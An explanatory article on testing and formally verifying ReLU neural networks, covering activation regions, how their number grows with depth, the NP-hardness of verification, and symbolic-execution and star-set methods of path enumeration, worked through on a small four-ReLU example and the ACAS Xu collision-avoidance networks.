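# Testing and verifying neural networks with exponentially many activation regions

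## What does it mean to test or verify a neural network?

Verifying a neural network means proving that the trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some set. The set is usually infinite, so running the network on every input is impossible. The field grew out of program verification, which develops automatic proofs about ordinary software. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces both neural networks and program verification to Alan Turing, who described machines that learn in 1948 and proved a small factorial program correct in 1949. Turing broke the program into single instructions, proved a fact about each one and combined these facts into a proof of the whole program.

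Most neural networks have no full specification. Nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, so nobody can prove that a network does it correctly. Verification deals with narrower requirements that can be defined mathematically. For example, a slight change in brightness should not change an image's classification from dog to zebra, and a collision-avoidance system should not report a clear path when another aircraft is approaching head-on.

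### Layers, weights and ReLUs

A neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another, and it computes its result in layers. Each unit in a layer, or neuron, multiplies the values from the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the products and adds another number called the bias. This sum is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron applies an activation function to it and passes the result on. Training sets the weights and biases, and verification starts once they are fixed.

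The activation function here is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z). It leaves a positive pre-activation z unchanged and turns any other value into zero. A ReLU is active when its pre-activation is positive and inactive otherwise.

Without ReLUs, a network's layers would collapse into a single layer, because each computes an affine function (weighted sums plus a constant) and an affine function of an affine function is also affine. ReLUs put bends in the function but leave it affine between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, call such a function piecewise linear, meaning that a finite number of convex pieces cover the input space and the function is affine on each piece. The convolution layers common in image networks are also piecewise linear, as is any chain of piecewise-linear layers.

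### A small example network

The following network is small enough to work through by hand, and it serves as the example from here on. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and four ReLUs in two layers:

- Layer one: a = ReLU(x1 + x2) and b = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- Layer two: c = ReLU(a + b − 1) and d = ReLU(a − b)
- Output: y = 2c + d

Running the network on one input is a forward pass. For x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 0.6 it goes like this:

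| Neuron | Pre-activation | Value after ReLU | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.8 | active |
| b | 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 | 0 | inactive |
| c | 0.8 + 0 − 1 = −0.2 | 0 | inactive |
| d | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 | 0.8 | active |

The output is y = 2 × 0 + 0.8 = 0.8. The last column is this input's activation pattern, which is 1001 if we write 1 for active and 0 for inactive in the order a, b, c, d.

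### Activation regions

If we know the pattern 1001 but not the input, then a = x1 + x2, b and c are zero, and d = a − b = x1 + x2. The output is therefore y = x1 + x2, with no ReLU left in the formula. At the input (0.8, 0.4), all four neurons are active, and the same substitution gives a different formula, y = 4x1 + 2x2 − 2.

The inputs that share a pattern form its activation region, and each neuron contributes one condition that these inputs must meet. For the pattern 1001, the conditions are x1 + x2 > 0 from both a and d, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 from b, and x1 + x2 − 1 ≤ 0 from c. Inside the square of allowed inputs, the region is a quadrilateral with corners at (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (−1, 1).

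The same thing happens in a network of any depth. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give the argument layer by layer. First-layer pre-activations are affine in the input for every pattern. Once the pattern fixes which neurons are active, each neuron in that layer outputs either its pre-activation or zero, both of which are affine in the input. The second layer's pre-activations are therefore affine too, and so on to the output. Requiring a pre-activation to be above zero, or at most zero, is then a linear inequality in the original inputs, and finitely many such inequalities define a polyhedron. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) notes that this takes one inequality per ReLU.

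Under the convention used here, a neuron with pre-activation exactly zero is inactive. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) counts it as both active and inactive, so that neighbouring regions share their border. The network's output is the same under both conventions, because neighbouring formulas agree on the border. Two different regions can also have the same formula. In the example, (−0.5, 0) has pattern 0000 and (0, −0.5) has pattern 0100, yet y is zero throughout both regions.

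### What a property looks like

A property pairs a precondition on the input with a postcondition on the output. It holds if every input that meets the precondition gives an output that meets the postcondition. *When to Trust AI* (2023) states the verification problem this way. A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but gives an output that violates the postcondition.

For the example network the precondition is always that x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1]. Two postconditions will recur:

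- y is at most 5. This property is true.
- y is at most 3.5. This property is false, and (1, 1) is a counterexample.

At (1, 1), a = 2, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 2, so y = 4. No allowed input gives a larger y. The sum a + b always equals 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 or 2x1, none of which can exceed 2, so c is at most 1. Also, d cannot exceed a, which is at most 2.

**Local robustness.** An image classifier scores each possible label and picks the one with the highest score. For a given image and a small number ε, the ε-box contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε. Local robustness has the precondition "the input lies in this box" and the postcondition "the label is the same as for the original". Albarghouthi's example is a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1. The box includes uniformly brighter and darker versions of the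 digit, as well as every other combination of small pixel changes.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) expresses "same label" as arithmetic by subtracting each label's score from the original label's score and requiring that no difference be negative. Subtraction also turns "y is at most 5" into 5 − y ≥ 0. Most properties in the literature can be written as a function that must stay at or above zero over a set of inputs.

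ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, then trained 45 small networks, totaling less than 3 megabytes, as a possible replacement. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made these networks a standard test case for verification. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system selects the option with the lowest score.

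One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote covers an intruder approaching from straight ahead. The precondition is that the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, and on a heading of at least 3.10 radians relative to the aircraft's own (almost exactly opposite), with the aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. These properties are still used in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), which lists 186 ACAS Xu problems, each pairing one property with one network, and allows a tool 116 seconds for each.

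A proof is only as useful as the property it establishes. Katz and colleagues checked another rule, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and slow. They found counterexamples in 35 networks, but later learned that the rule was wrong and the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. Albarghouthi argues that choosing the right properties is harder than verifying them.

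### Testing, falsification and verification

Testing means running the network on a finite number of inputs and checking the outputs. In the example, the inputs with y above 3.5 fill a corner covering about 0.43 percent of the square. A random sample of 100 inputs would miss that corner about 65 percent of the time, and the tester would see nothing wrong. Testing more inputs helps but does not prove that the network has no faults. Engineers had tested earlier collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Katz and colleagues point out that such testing cannot rule out faults in a network whose inputs vary continuously.

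Falsification is a deliberate search for a counterexample, for instance by moving the input step by step in the direction that raises y. It uses each run more efficiently than random testing. A single counterexample proves the property false, and anyone can check it with a forward pass. If the search finds none, the property may be true, or the search may have missed a counterexample.

Verification aims to prove that a property holds for every input in a given set. A verifier returns one of three results: the property holds, it fails, or the answer is unknown. Many tools check whether any input violates the property. In the terminology of *Learning to Split* (2025), this query is "satisfiable" (SAT) if such an input exists and "unsatisfiable" (UNSAT) if none does, so UNSAT means the property holds.

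Image classification shows the gap between testing and proof. One network in the 2026 competition correctly labels 83.54 percent of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Ladner and colleagues report that a leading verifier could certify for 66.04 percent of the images that the network's answer stays the same when each pixel changes by up to two brightness levels (ε = 2/255). For another 6.58 percent, the verifier reached its 1,000-second limit without a verdict.

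A verifier is sound if it never confirms a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it decides whether each property holds. Definitions of completeness vary, and Szász and colleagues require only that a complete verifier confirm every true property. They observe that a crude procedure can meet this definition by searching for a counterexample and answering "true" if it finds none. That procedure is not sound, because it also confirms any false property whose counterexamples it misses.

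Soundness normally refers to the network as a function on real numbers. A computer runs the network in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, so the result can depend on the precision or the order of the additions. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 instead of 1. Szász and colleagues exploited such differences to build networks that behave differently in a particular computing environment than in exact arithmetic, and used them to mislead every verifier they tested.

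Verifiers rarely compute exactly which outputs a network can reach. In the example, y can take any value from 0 to 4. The interval from 0 to 4.5 is an over-approximation because it contains all of these values and some unreachable ones. It is enough to prove that y never exceeds 5. The interval from 0 to 8 is also an over-approximation, but it proves neither property, and the values above 5 in it are not evidence of a fault. A bound on the output can therefore replace the exact extreme whenever the bound is tight enough to prove the property. Finding the exact extreme is computationally hard in general, as *Fast and Complete* (2020) explains, while finding a looser bound takes much less computation.

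An under-approximation contains only reachable values but may omit some. If it includes a value above 3.5, the second property is false; otherwise, the property could still be true or false. Katz and colleagues describe making an under-approximation by slightly narrowing a neuron's range so that the neuron can only be active, or only inactive. Any counterexample found after the narrowing is real, but finding none does not prove the property.

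None of this is difficult on a single activation region. The output is affine there and the region is a polyhedron, so linear programming finds the exact maximum. On region 1001, for instance, y = x1 + x2 never exceeds 1, and both example properties hold. A verifier that checked every region this way would be sound and complete, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, just as n if-statements in a program allow up to 2ⁿ paths. This growth is known as path explosion. Some patterns match no input (in the example, d cannot be active while a is inactive), but the upper limit is 16 patterns for the example's four ReLUs and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 in an ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues found that giving every ReLU to a general-purpose solver as an either-or choice leads to this growth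 in practice too, and works only for very small networks.

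## How many activation regions does a network have?

A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ conceivable activation patterns, but usually far fewer are feasible, meaning that at least one allowed input produces them. A property that covers only a small part of the input space involves even fewer, because only the regions overlapping that part matter. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes the global number of regions, over all inputs, from the local number around one input. Most published bounds are on the global number.

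### The nine regions of the example network

In the example network, 9 of the 16 patterns are feasible. Once the states of a and b are known, the pre-activations of c and d are simple formulas in x1 and x2:

| Layer one | Pre-activation of c | Pre-activation of d | Feasible patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b active | 2x1 − 1 | 2x2 | 1111, 1110, 1101, 1100 |
| only a active | x1 + x2 − 1 | x1 + x2 | 1011, 1001 |
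| only b active | x1 − x2 − 1 | x2 − x1 | 0110, 0100 |
| neither active | −1 | 0 | 0000 |

When a and b are both active, c depends only on x1 and d only on x2, and all four combinations of their states occur. When only a is active, d receives the same positive value as a, so it is active, while c can be in either state. When only b is active, d receives a negative value, so it is inactive, and c can again be in either state. When neither a nor b is active, c and d receive constants, so only one pattern occurs.

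A robustness property would involve even fewer regions. If x1 and x2 each stay within 0.1 of their values at the input (0.2, 0.6), the pattern is always 1001. If the limit is 0.2 instead, some inputs have x1 + x2 above 1, where c is active, so the property involves two regions, 1001 and 1011.

The number of regions also depends on how a region is defined, and Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in the literature. Some depend on the states of the neurons, and others only on the function that the network computes. In the example, y is zero on three neighbouring activation regions (0000, 0100 and 1100). Merging them leaves seven regions, one for each distinct formula. The merged region has an inward corner at (0, 0), so if regions must be convex, it has to be split in two, which gives eight. A verifier that checks each activation pattern separately still has nine cases to check.

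### One layer of ReLUs

In a network with a single layer of ReLUs, each neuron changes state where its pre-activation is zero. With two inputs this boundary is a straight line, so n neurons cut the plane into regions along n lines. The nth line crosses at most n − 1 earlier lines, which divide it into at most n segments, and each segment splits one existing region in two. The plane starts as one region, so n lines produce at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) regions.

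The argument extends to more inputs, with hyperplanes instead of lines. For m inputs, the maximum is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, note that randomly chosen weights reach this maximum, because random hyperplanes are almost never parallel and almost never meet in larger numbers than they have to. For 100 ReLUs and 2 inputs the sum is 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051, compared with about 10³⁰ conceivable patterns.

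The bound becomes less useful as the number of inputs grows. With 100 ReLUs and 50 inputs, it already exceeds half of 2¹⁰⁰. When the number of inputs m reaches the number of ReLUs n, the sum includes every C(n, i) and equals 2ⁿ. With at least as many inputs as ReLUs, and weights in general position, every pattern is feasible because one can choose any value for each pre-activation and solve the resulting linear equations for an input that produces those values. The one-layer bound therefore does not rule out any pattern for a layer of 100 ReLUs reading a 784-pixel image, at least when the pixels can take any real value.

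### How depth multiplies regions

The boundaries bend in later layers. In the example, the boundary of c runs from (0, −1) to (0.5, −0.5), then straight up to (0.5, 0.5), then to (0, 1), changing direction where it meets the boundaries of a and b. A straight boundary can cross another line at most once, but a bent one can cross the same line several times and so cut through more regions.

The tent map shows how far this can go. It is a function of one input between 0 and 1, built from two ReLUs:

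g(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2).

The function g rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0. Feeding the output into a second copy of g gives g(g(x)), which rises and falls twice and has four linear pieces, because g maps each half of the original interval onto the full range from 0 to 1. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so a network with k copies has 2k ReLUs and 2ᵏ pieces. Ten copies use 20 ReLUs and give 1,024 pieces, whereas one layer of 20 ReLUs on a single input gives at most 21.

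Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, describe a similar network in which each layer of four ReLUs multiplies the number of pieces by four. The pieces in such networks are not independent, because they all share one set of weights. Alexandr and Montúfar (2025), in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, derive polynomial equations that the outputs must satisfy as a result, and suggest that verifiers could use these equations as extra constraints.

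With more inputs, a network can fold each input coordinate separately, and the effects multiply. Montúfar and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, used this idea to prove a lower bound on the worst case. For L layers of w ReLUs and m inputs, with w at least m, some choice of weights gives at least

⌊w/m⌋^(m(L − 1)) × [C(w, 0) + … + C(w, m)]

regions, where ⌊w/m⌋ is w/m rounded down. For 100 ReLUs in five layers of 20, with 2 inputs, this comes to 10⁸ × 211, or about 2 × 10¹⁰. A single layer with the same 100 ReLUs has at most 5,051. The original paper explained how to build the network without writing out every layer as a formula, which *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions of Ternary ReLU* (2025) later did. Matus Telgarsky's 2015 work on the benefits of depth also established that the maximum can grow exponentially with the number of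 layers.

Depth does not always increase the number of regions. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, showed that if the inputs outnumber the ReLUs, a shallow network can have more regions than any deep one with the same number of ReLUs. A single layer of n ReLUs can then reach all 2ⁿ patterns. A deep network cannot, because when its whole first layer is inactive, the later layers receive constants and have only one pattern. The example network loses patterns in the same way and has nine regions, whereas a single layer of four ReLUs on two inputs could have 11.

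### What trained networks look like

The worst-case constructions need carefully chosen weights. Hanin and Rolnick studied the average case instead. They proved that a network with random weights and biases has, on average, at most

(Tn)ᵐ / m!

activation regions per unit volume of input space, when there are at least as many ReLUs as inputs. The number T depends on how steeply the neurons respond to the input and how tightly the biases cluster. The number of layers does not appear in the formula, although the steepness behind T can depend on depth in narrow networks.

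They explain this by considering a line through the input space. For the line to cross many regions, a typical neuron must switch on and off many times along it, which means its pre-activation must repeatedly cross zero. This requires either very steep slopes or closely coordinated weights. The tent map has both, since after k copies its slope is 2ᵏ, and the second ReLU in each copy switches exactly halfway up the range. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), an earlier paper by the same pair, found that the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

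The theorem applies during training only if T stays bounded, which is not guaranteed, so Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions as networks trained. For networks learning to classify handwritten digits, they counted the regions on planes through the origin and two training images. The count started near n²/2, then dipped slightly and recovered over 20 passes through the data. They then tried a task where extra regions should help, memorising random labels for random points in the plane. A network with 96 ReLUs in three layers started with about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and training increased this number by at most a small constant factor.

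In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) counted every region of small networks trained to tell three clusters of points apart. The table gives their averages for networks with four inputs and layers of 16 ReLUs, next to the values from the formulas above.

| Layers | ReLUs | Conceivable patterns | Worst case, at least | Measured after training | One layer with as many ReLUs, at most |
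|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 65,536 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 2,517 |
| 2 | 32 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 644,352 | 42,243 | 41,449 |
| 3 | 48 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁸ | about 223,000 | 213,053 |
| 4 | 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ | about 624,000 | 679,121 |

Even with four layers, the measured counts stay within 10 percent of the one-layer formula, except in very narrow networks, where they fall well below it. Networks with four layers of four ReLUs averaged 448 regions, compared with 2,517 for one layer of 16.

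These numbers are small only compared with the worst case. In Hanin and Rolnick's estimate, nᵐ/m! regions for n ReLUs and m inputs, the number of inputs is the exponent. For 300 ReLUs and five inputs, the size of an ACAS Xu network, the estimate is about 2 × 10¹⁰ regions. That is far fewer than the 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible patterns, but still a great many to check with one linear program each. For 10,000 ReLUs and a 784-pixel image, the estimate is roughly 10¹²⁰⁰. Gaines and Bi encountered this growth in a network of 128 ReLUs that predicts house prices from eight inputs. They stopped the search at 8 million regions, but a single layer of 128 ReLUs with eight inputs could have about 1.5 × 10¹².

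Their main theorems concern how the regions fit together. Two regions are neighbours if they share a face, such as an edge in two dimensions. For almost all choices of weights, a region of a network with m inputs has at most 2m neighbours on average, whatever the network's width and depth. In the example, 12 shared edges join the nine regions, an average of about 2.7 neighbours each against a limit of 4. Getting from any region to any other takes at most (w + 1)ᴸ border crossings for L layers of width w, regardless of the number of inputs. For four layers of 16 this limit is 83,521, but the networks with four inputs needed only about 76 crossings. A region therefore has few neighbours on average even when the total number of regions is enormous, which helps enumeration algorithms move from one region to the next but does not reduce the number they must list. Regions that contain training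 data tended to have more neighbours than average.

### Why verification is NP-hard

An efficient verifier might avoid listing regions, but complexity theory limits what it can achieve across all networks. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time polynomial in the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm.

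The usual NP-hardness proof for neural networks starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The task is to find out whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Katz and colleagues translated such formulas into ReLU networks in 2017. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found a mistake in the translation. One group of ReLUs was meant to reject inputs that were not close to 0 or 1, but it also accepted every value in between. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof and simplified it so that it needs only one layer of ReLUs.

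In their simplified network, each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network then combines two kinds of terms:

- For each variable x, two ReLUs compute ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2). This is the distance from x to 1/2, and it reaches its maximum of 1/2 only when x is 0 or 1.
- For each clause, one ReLU computes ReLU(1 − s), where s adds up the clause's three entries and a negated variable counts as 1 − x. When all inputs are 0 or 1, the result is 0 for a satisfied clause and 1 for a violated one.

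The output is the sum of the variable terms minus the sum of the clause terms. With v variables, it is at most v/2, and it equals v/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is satisfied.

For the formula "(p or q or r) and (not p or q or not r)", the input p = 1, q = 0, r = 0 satisfies both clauses and gives an output of 3/2, the maximum for three variables. Changing r to 1 makes the second clause fail and lowers the output to 1/2. Setting all three inputs to 1/2 makes both clause terms zero, but it also makes the variable terms zero, so the output is 0.

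The property "the output is always below v/2" is therefore false exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. The network has only two ReLUs per variable and one per clause, so a verifier that could decide every property quickly could also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is in NP. Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern as the certificate, because linear programming can find a counterexample in polynomial time once the right pattern is given. When a property holds, nobody knows a comparably short certificate that works in general. Wurm (2025) shows in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that deciding whether a ReLU network satisfies a rule of the form "if the input meets this condition, the output meets that one" is co-NP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for statements about all inputs.

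Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem remains NP-hard even when every weight and bias is limited to three values, namely zero, one positive number and one negative number. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating a network's maximum output within any fixed factor is NP-hard.

They also examined networks with few inputs, where listing the regions looks most promising. With h layers of at most n ReLUs and m inputs, the number of regions grows at most like n to the power hm, so enumeration takes polynomial time for fixed h and m. But the exponent rises quickly as h and m grow. Froese and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better in general, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. If the depth has no limit,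 checking whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even for a single input. A fixed limit on the total number of ReLUs does remove the difficulty, because it also limits the number of patterns.

Counting the regions is harder still. Stargalla and colleagues proved that exact counting is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one layer of ReLUs. A fast way to count regions would also give a fast way to count the satisfying assignments of any logical formula, which is at least as hard as finding one. For networks with m inputs and three or more layers of ReLUs, even estimating the number of regions within a factor smaller than 2ᵐ + 1 is NP-hard. That result applies to regions defined by the network's function, and it leaves open how hard it is to estimate the number of activation regions.

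These are all worst-case results. Unless P = NP, they rule out an algorithm that is fast on every network, but they do not show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. The proofs use networks whose weights encode a logical formula, and training is not designed to produce such weights. However, Sälzer and Lange point out that practical networks easily meet the structural conditions for hardness, so an ordinary architecture does not guarantee that verification is easy.

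The number of regions also doesn't determine how hard a proof will be. Stargalla and colleagues built networks with two layers of ReLUs that output zero everywhere if a formula is unsatisfiable. In that case the network's function has a single linear piece, but recognising this is as hard as showing that the formula has no solution. Fifty tent maps composed in sequence have 2⁵⁰ pieces, but it is easy to prove that the output stays between 0 and 1, since each map sends that interval to itself.

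## What happens if every activation pattern is explored like a program path?

A ReLU does the work of an if-statement, so we can rewrite a trained network as an ordinary program and explore its paths with the methods that already exist for software. The example network becomes:

```
a = x1 + x2
if a <= 0: a = 0
b = x1 - x2
if b <= 0: b = 0
c = a + b - 1
if c <= 0: c = 0
d = a - b
if d <= 0: d = 0
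y = 2*c + d
```

Every run passes the same four if-statements, and the list of their outcomes is both the program path and the activation pattern. *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks* (Schlüter and Nolte, 2022) gives the general translation. The resulting programs have no loops and contain only affine assignments and branches on a linear inequality, so in that respect they are easier to analyse than most software. One matrix and one vector are enough to store the current values as formulas in the input, however long the path is.

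### Symbolic execution of the example

Symbolic execution dates from the 1970s. It runs a program on symbols, here x1 and x2, instead of numbers. At each if-statement it follows both branches and notes the condition for taking each one. The conditions along a path form its path condition. If no allowed input meets the path condition, the execution abandons the path. On the example it goes as follows:

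1. The value of a starts as x1 + x2, which can have either sign in the square of allowed inputs. One branch keeps a = x1 + x2 under the condition x1 + x2 > 0. The other sets a = 0 under the condition x1 + x2 ≤ 0.
2. Both branches split again on the sign of x1 − x2. This gives four partial paths, 11, 10, 01 and 00, all feasible.
3. Only 00 fixes the state of c, as inactive. The prefix 001 is therefore infeasible, and the execution drops both patterns that begin with it, 0010 and 0011, without looking at d. Seven prefixes remain.
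4. Only the prefixes 111 and 110 split on d, which leaves the nine feasible patterns already counted.

Linear programming can do the feasibility checks, but it can accept regions with no area. For example, pattern 1000 requires x1 + x2 > 0 for a and x1 + x2 ≤ 0 for d, which is a contradiction. Linear programming normally uses ≥ instead of >, so both conditions hold on the line x1 + x2 = 0 and the solver accepts the pattern. To avoid this, *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) looks for the largest ball that fits inside the candidate region and discards the region if the radius is practically zero.

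To check a property, we maximise y on each surviving path, counting the border as part of the region:

| Pattern | Output y | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 4x1 + 2x2 − 2 | 4 |
| 1110 | 4x1 − 2 | 2 |
| 1101 | 2x2 | 1 |
| 1011 | 3x1 + 3x2 − 2 | 4 |
| 1001 | x1 + x2 | 1 |
| 0110 | 2x1 − 2x2 − 2 | 2 |
| 1100, 0100, 0000 | 0 | 0 |

No path exceeds 5, so the first property holds. Two paths exceed 3.5, and the linear program for 1011 returns the counterexample (1, 1).

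With pruning, the number of checks depends on how many patterns are feasible. Every feasible prefix extends to at least one feasible pattern, so if there are R feasible patterns, there are at most R feasible prefixes of each length. A network with n ReLUs therefore needs at most 2nR feasibility checks, while checking every complete pattern takes 2ⁿ. The example is too small to benefit, since testing every branch takes 28 checks and testing the complete patterns takes only 16.

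### What pruning saves and what it costs

In *Neural Network Verification with DSE* (dynamic symbolic execution), Böing, Howar and colleagues (2022) measured the benefit on larger networks. Only about 1 percent of the conceivable patterns in their tests were feasible. Their method extends every surviving path by one layer and discards the infeasible results before moving to the next layer. They ran it on a server with 72 processors. For comparison, they gave the whole problem to MathSAT and Z3, two general-purpose solvers that decide whether a logical formula containing arithmetic has a solution.

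| Task | ReLUs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| List all 524,288 paths, then check each | 19 | unfinished after 5 days |
| Prune after each layer | 19 | 5 hours |
| Prune after each layer, in parallel | 19 | 50 minutes |
| Prune after each layer, in parallel | 38 | 15 hours |
| Check one property on the paths found | 38 | 5 minutes 25 seconds |
| Check it on the whole network with MathSAT | 38 | 43 minutes |
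| Check it on the whole network with Z3 | 38 | 5.9 days |

For a single property, listing the paths and checking them took about 21 times as long as solving the whole problem with MathSAT. But the list of feasible paths does not depend on the postcondition, so a second property on the same inputs would require only the final check. If MathSAT and the final check each took as long on every property as on this one, enumeration would take less total time than MathSAT from the 24th property on. The ACAS Xu problems in the 2026 competition average only about four per network.

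The break-even figure is an extrapolation from one property, and Böing and colleagues call their implementation very unoptimised. The two solvers also differed by a factor of nearly 200, far more than the gap between enumeration and MathSAT.

### Moving whole sets through the network

Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, explore the same paths geometrically. They start with the set of all allowed inputs and compute the set of values that each layer can produce from it. A polyhedron stored as a list of inequalities is awkward for this job, because applying a weight matrix to it requires a slow conversion between faces and corners. They use star sets instead. A star set has a centre c, a matrix G and a polyhedron P, and it contains every point

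c + Gα, where α lies in P.

An affine layer with weights W and biases v changes c to Wc + v and G to WG, and leaves P unchanged. An inequality on the current values becomes an inequality on α, which is added to those that define P.

In the example, c starts at zero, G is the identity matrix and P is the square, so α is the input itself. The first affine step gives G the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), for the pre-activations of a and b. Linear programming finds that a's pre-activation ranges from −2 to 2, so the set splits in two:

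- **a active:** P gains the condition α1 + α2 ≥ 0, and G stays as it is.
- **a inactive:** P gains the condition α1 + α2 ≤ 0, and the first row of G becomes zero. The set collapses to a line segment on which a is 0 and b's pre-activation runs from −2 to 2.

If the range had been entirely on one side of zero, there would have been no split. The method is symbolic execution in matrix form, with the symbolic values in c and G and the path condition in P. It introduces no approximation, and because α is still the original input, any unsafe output can be traced directly to a counterexample.

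Much of the paper is about avoiding linear programs. The software keeps one concrete point from each star set. If a neuron's pre-activation is positive at that point, only its minimum still needs checking. The software also keeps a zonotope (an affine image of a box) that contains the star set. A simple sum gives the zonotope's bounds, and if these fix the neuron's sign, no linear program is needed. The order of exploration also matters. In an early version, following each path to its end before starting the next settled about 120 of 180 ACAS Xu problems within ten minutes each, compared with about 90 for a search that advanced all paths together. The gain came mainly from false properties, where the search can stop at the first counterexample.

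With all the improvements, a laptop running 12 threads solved all 180 problems (four properties on each of 45 networks), and the slowest took just under seven minutes. One of the problems had 484,555 paths and took 11 minutes on a single thread, but about 15 seconds on a 48-core server. On another ACAS Xu property, with 338,600 paths, the original software for this method took 12,576 seconds and the improved version took 88. Both versions explored the same paths, so the speedup came entirely from processing each path faster.

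Better engineering does not reduce the number of paths, though. For one ACAS Xu property that covers the entire input space, the software explored hundreds of millions of paths for well over an hour and a half before it found a counterexample.

### Networks as decision trees

Schlüter and Nolte organise the results of symbolic execution as a decision tree, which they call a typed affine decision structure (TADS). Each inner node tests whether the input satisfies a linear inequality, and each leaf holds an affine function. For the example network and the input (0.2, 0.6), the tree tests whether x1 + x2 is above 0 (yes), whether x1 − x2 is above 0 (no) and whether x1 + x2 is above 1 (no). The leaf holds y = x1 + x2, which gives 0.8, the same as the forward pass. This path has no test for d, because pruning removes any test with only one possible outcome. Pruning reduces the whole tree from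 16 leaves and 15 tests to nine leaves and eight tests.

A TADS computes exactly the same output as the network for every input, so an explanation read from it is accurate. Many other explanation methods fit a simpler model that only approximates the network near one input. But a TADS may be too large for anyone to read, since the tree can have up to 2ⁿ leaves for a network with n neurons. Schlüter and Nolte expect scalability to remain a problem for full trees because most networks of interest have at least 100 neurons.

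They therefore also define partial trees, whose leaves may stop partway through the network. An unfinished leaf stores the affine formula reached so far and the number of the next program statement, so a user can continue from only the leaves that matter. Everything beyond an unfinished leaf remains unexplored, so a partial tree proves a property only if some other method covers those leaves.

### Lines and planes

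Restricting the inputs also keeps the enumeration small. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) computes a network's exact behaviour along a line. Within one linear piece, each pre-activation changes at a constant rate along the line, so its zero crossing is easy to find. The algorithm cuts the line at these crossings and repeats the process for the next layer within each piece.

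Take the line x2 = 0.6 in the example, with x1 running from −1 to 1. The first layer cuts it at −0.6, where a becomes active, and at 0.6, where b does. In the second layer, c becomes active at 0.4, which cuts the middle piece in two:

| x1 from | to | y |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| −0.6 | 0.4 | x1 + 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 3x1 − 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 4x1 − 0.8 |

The highest value of y on this line is 3.2, so y never exceeds 3.5 there. This proves the bound for infinitely many inputs, but the property is false because the square contains counterexamples off the line.

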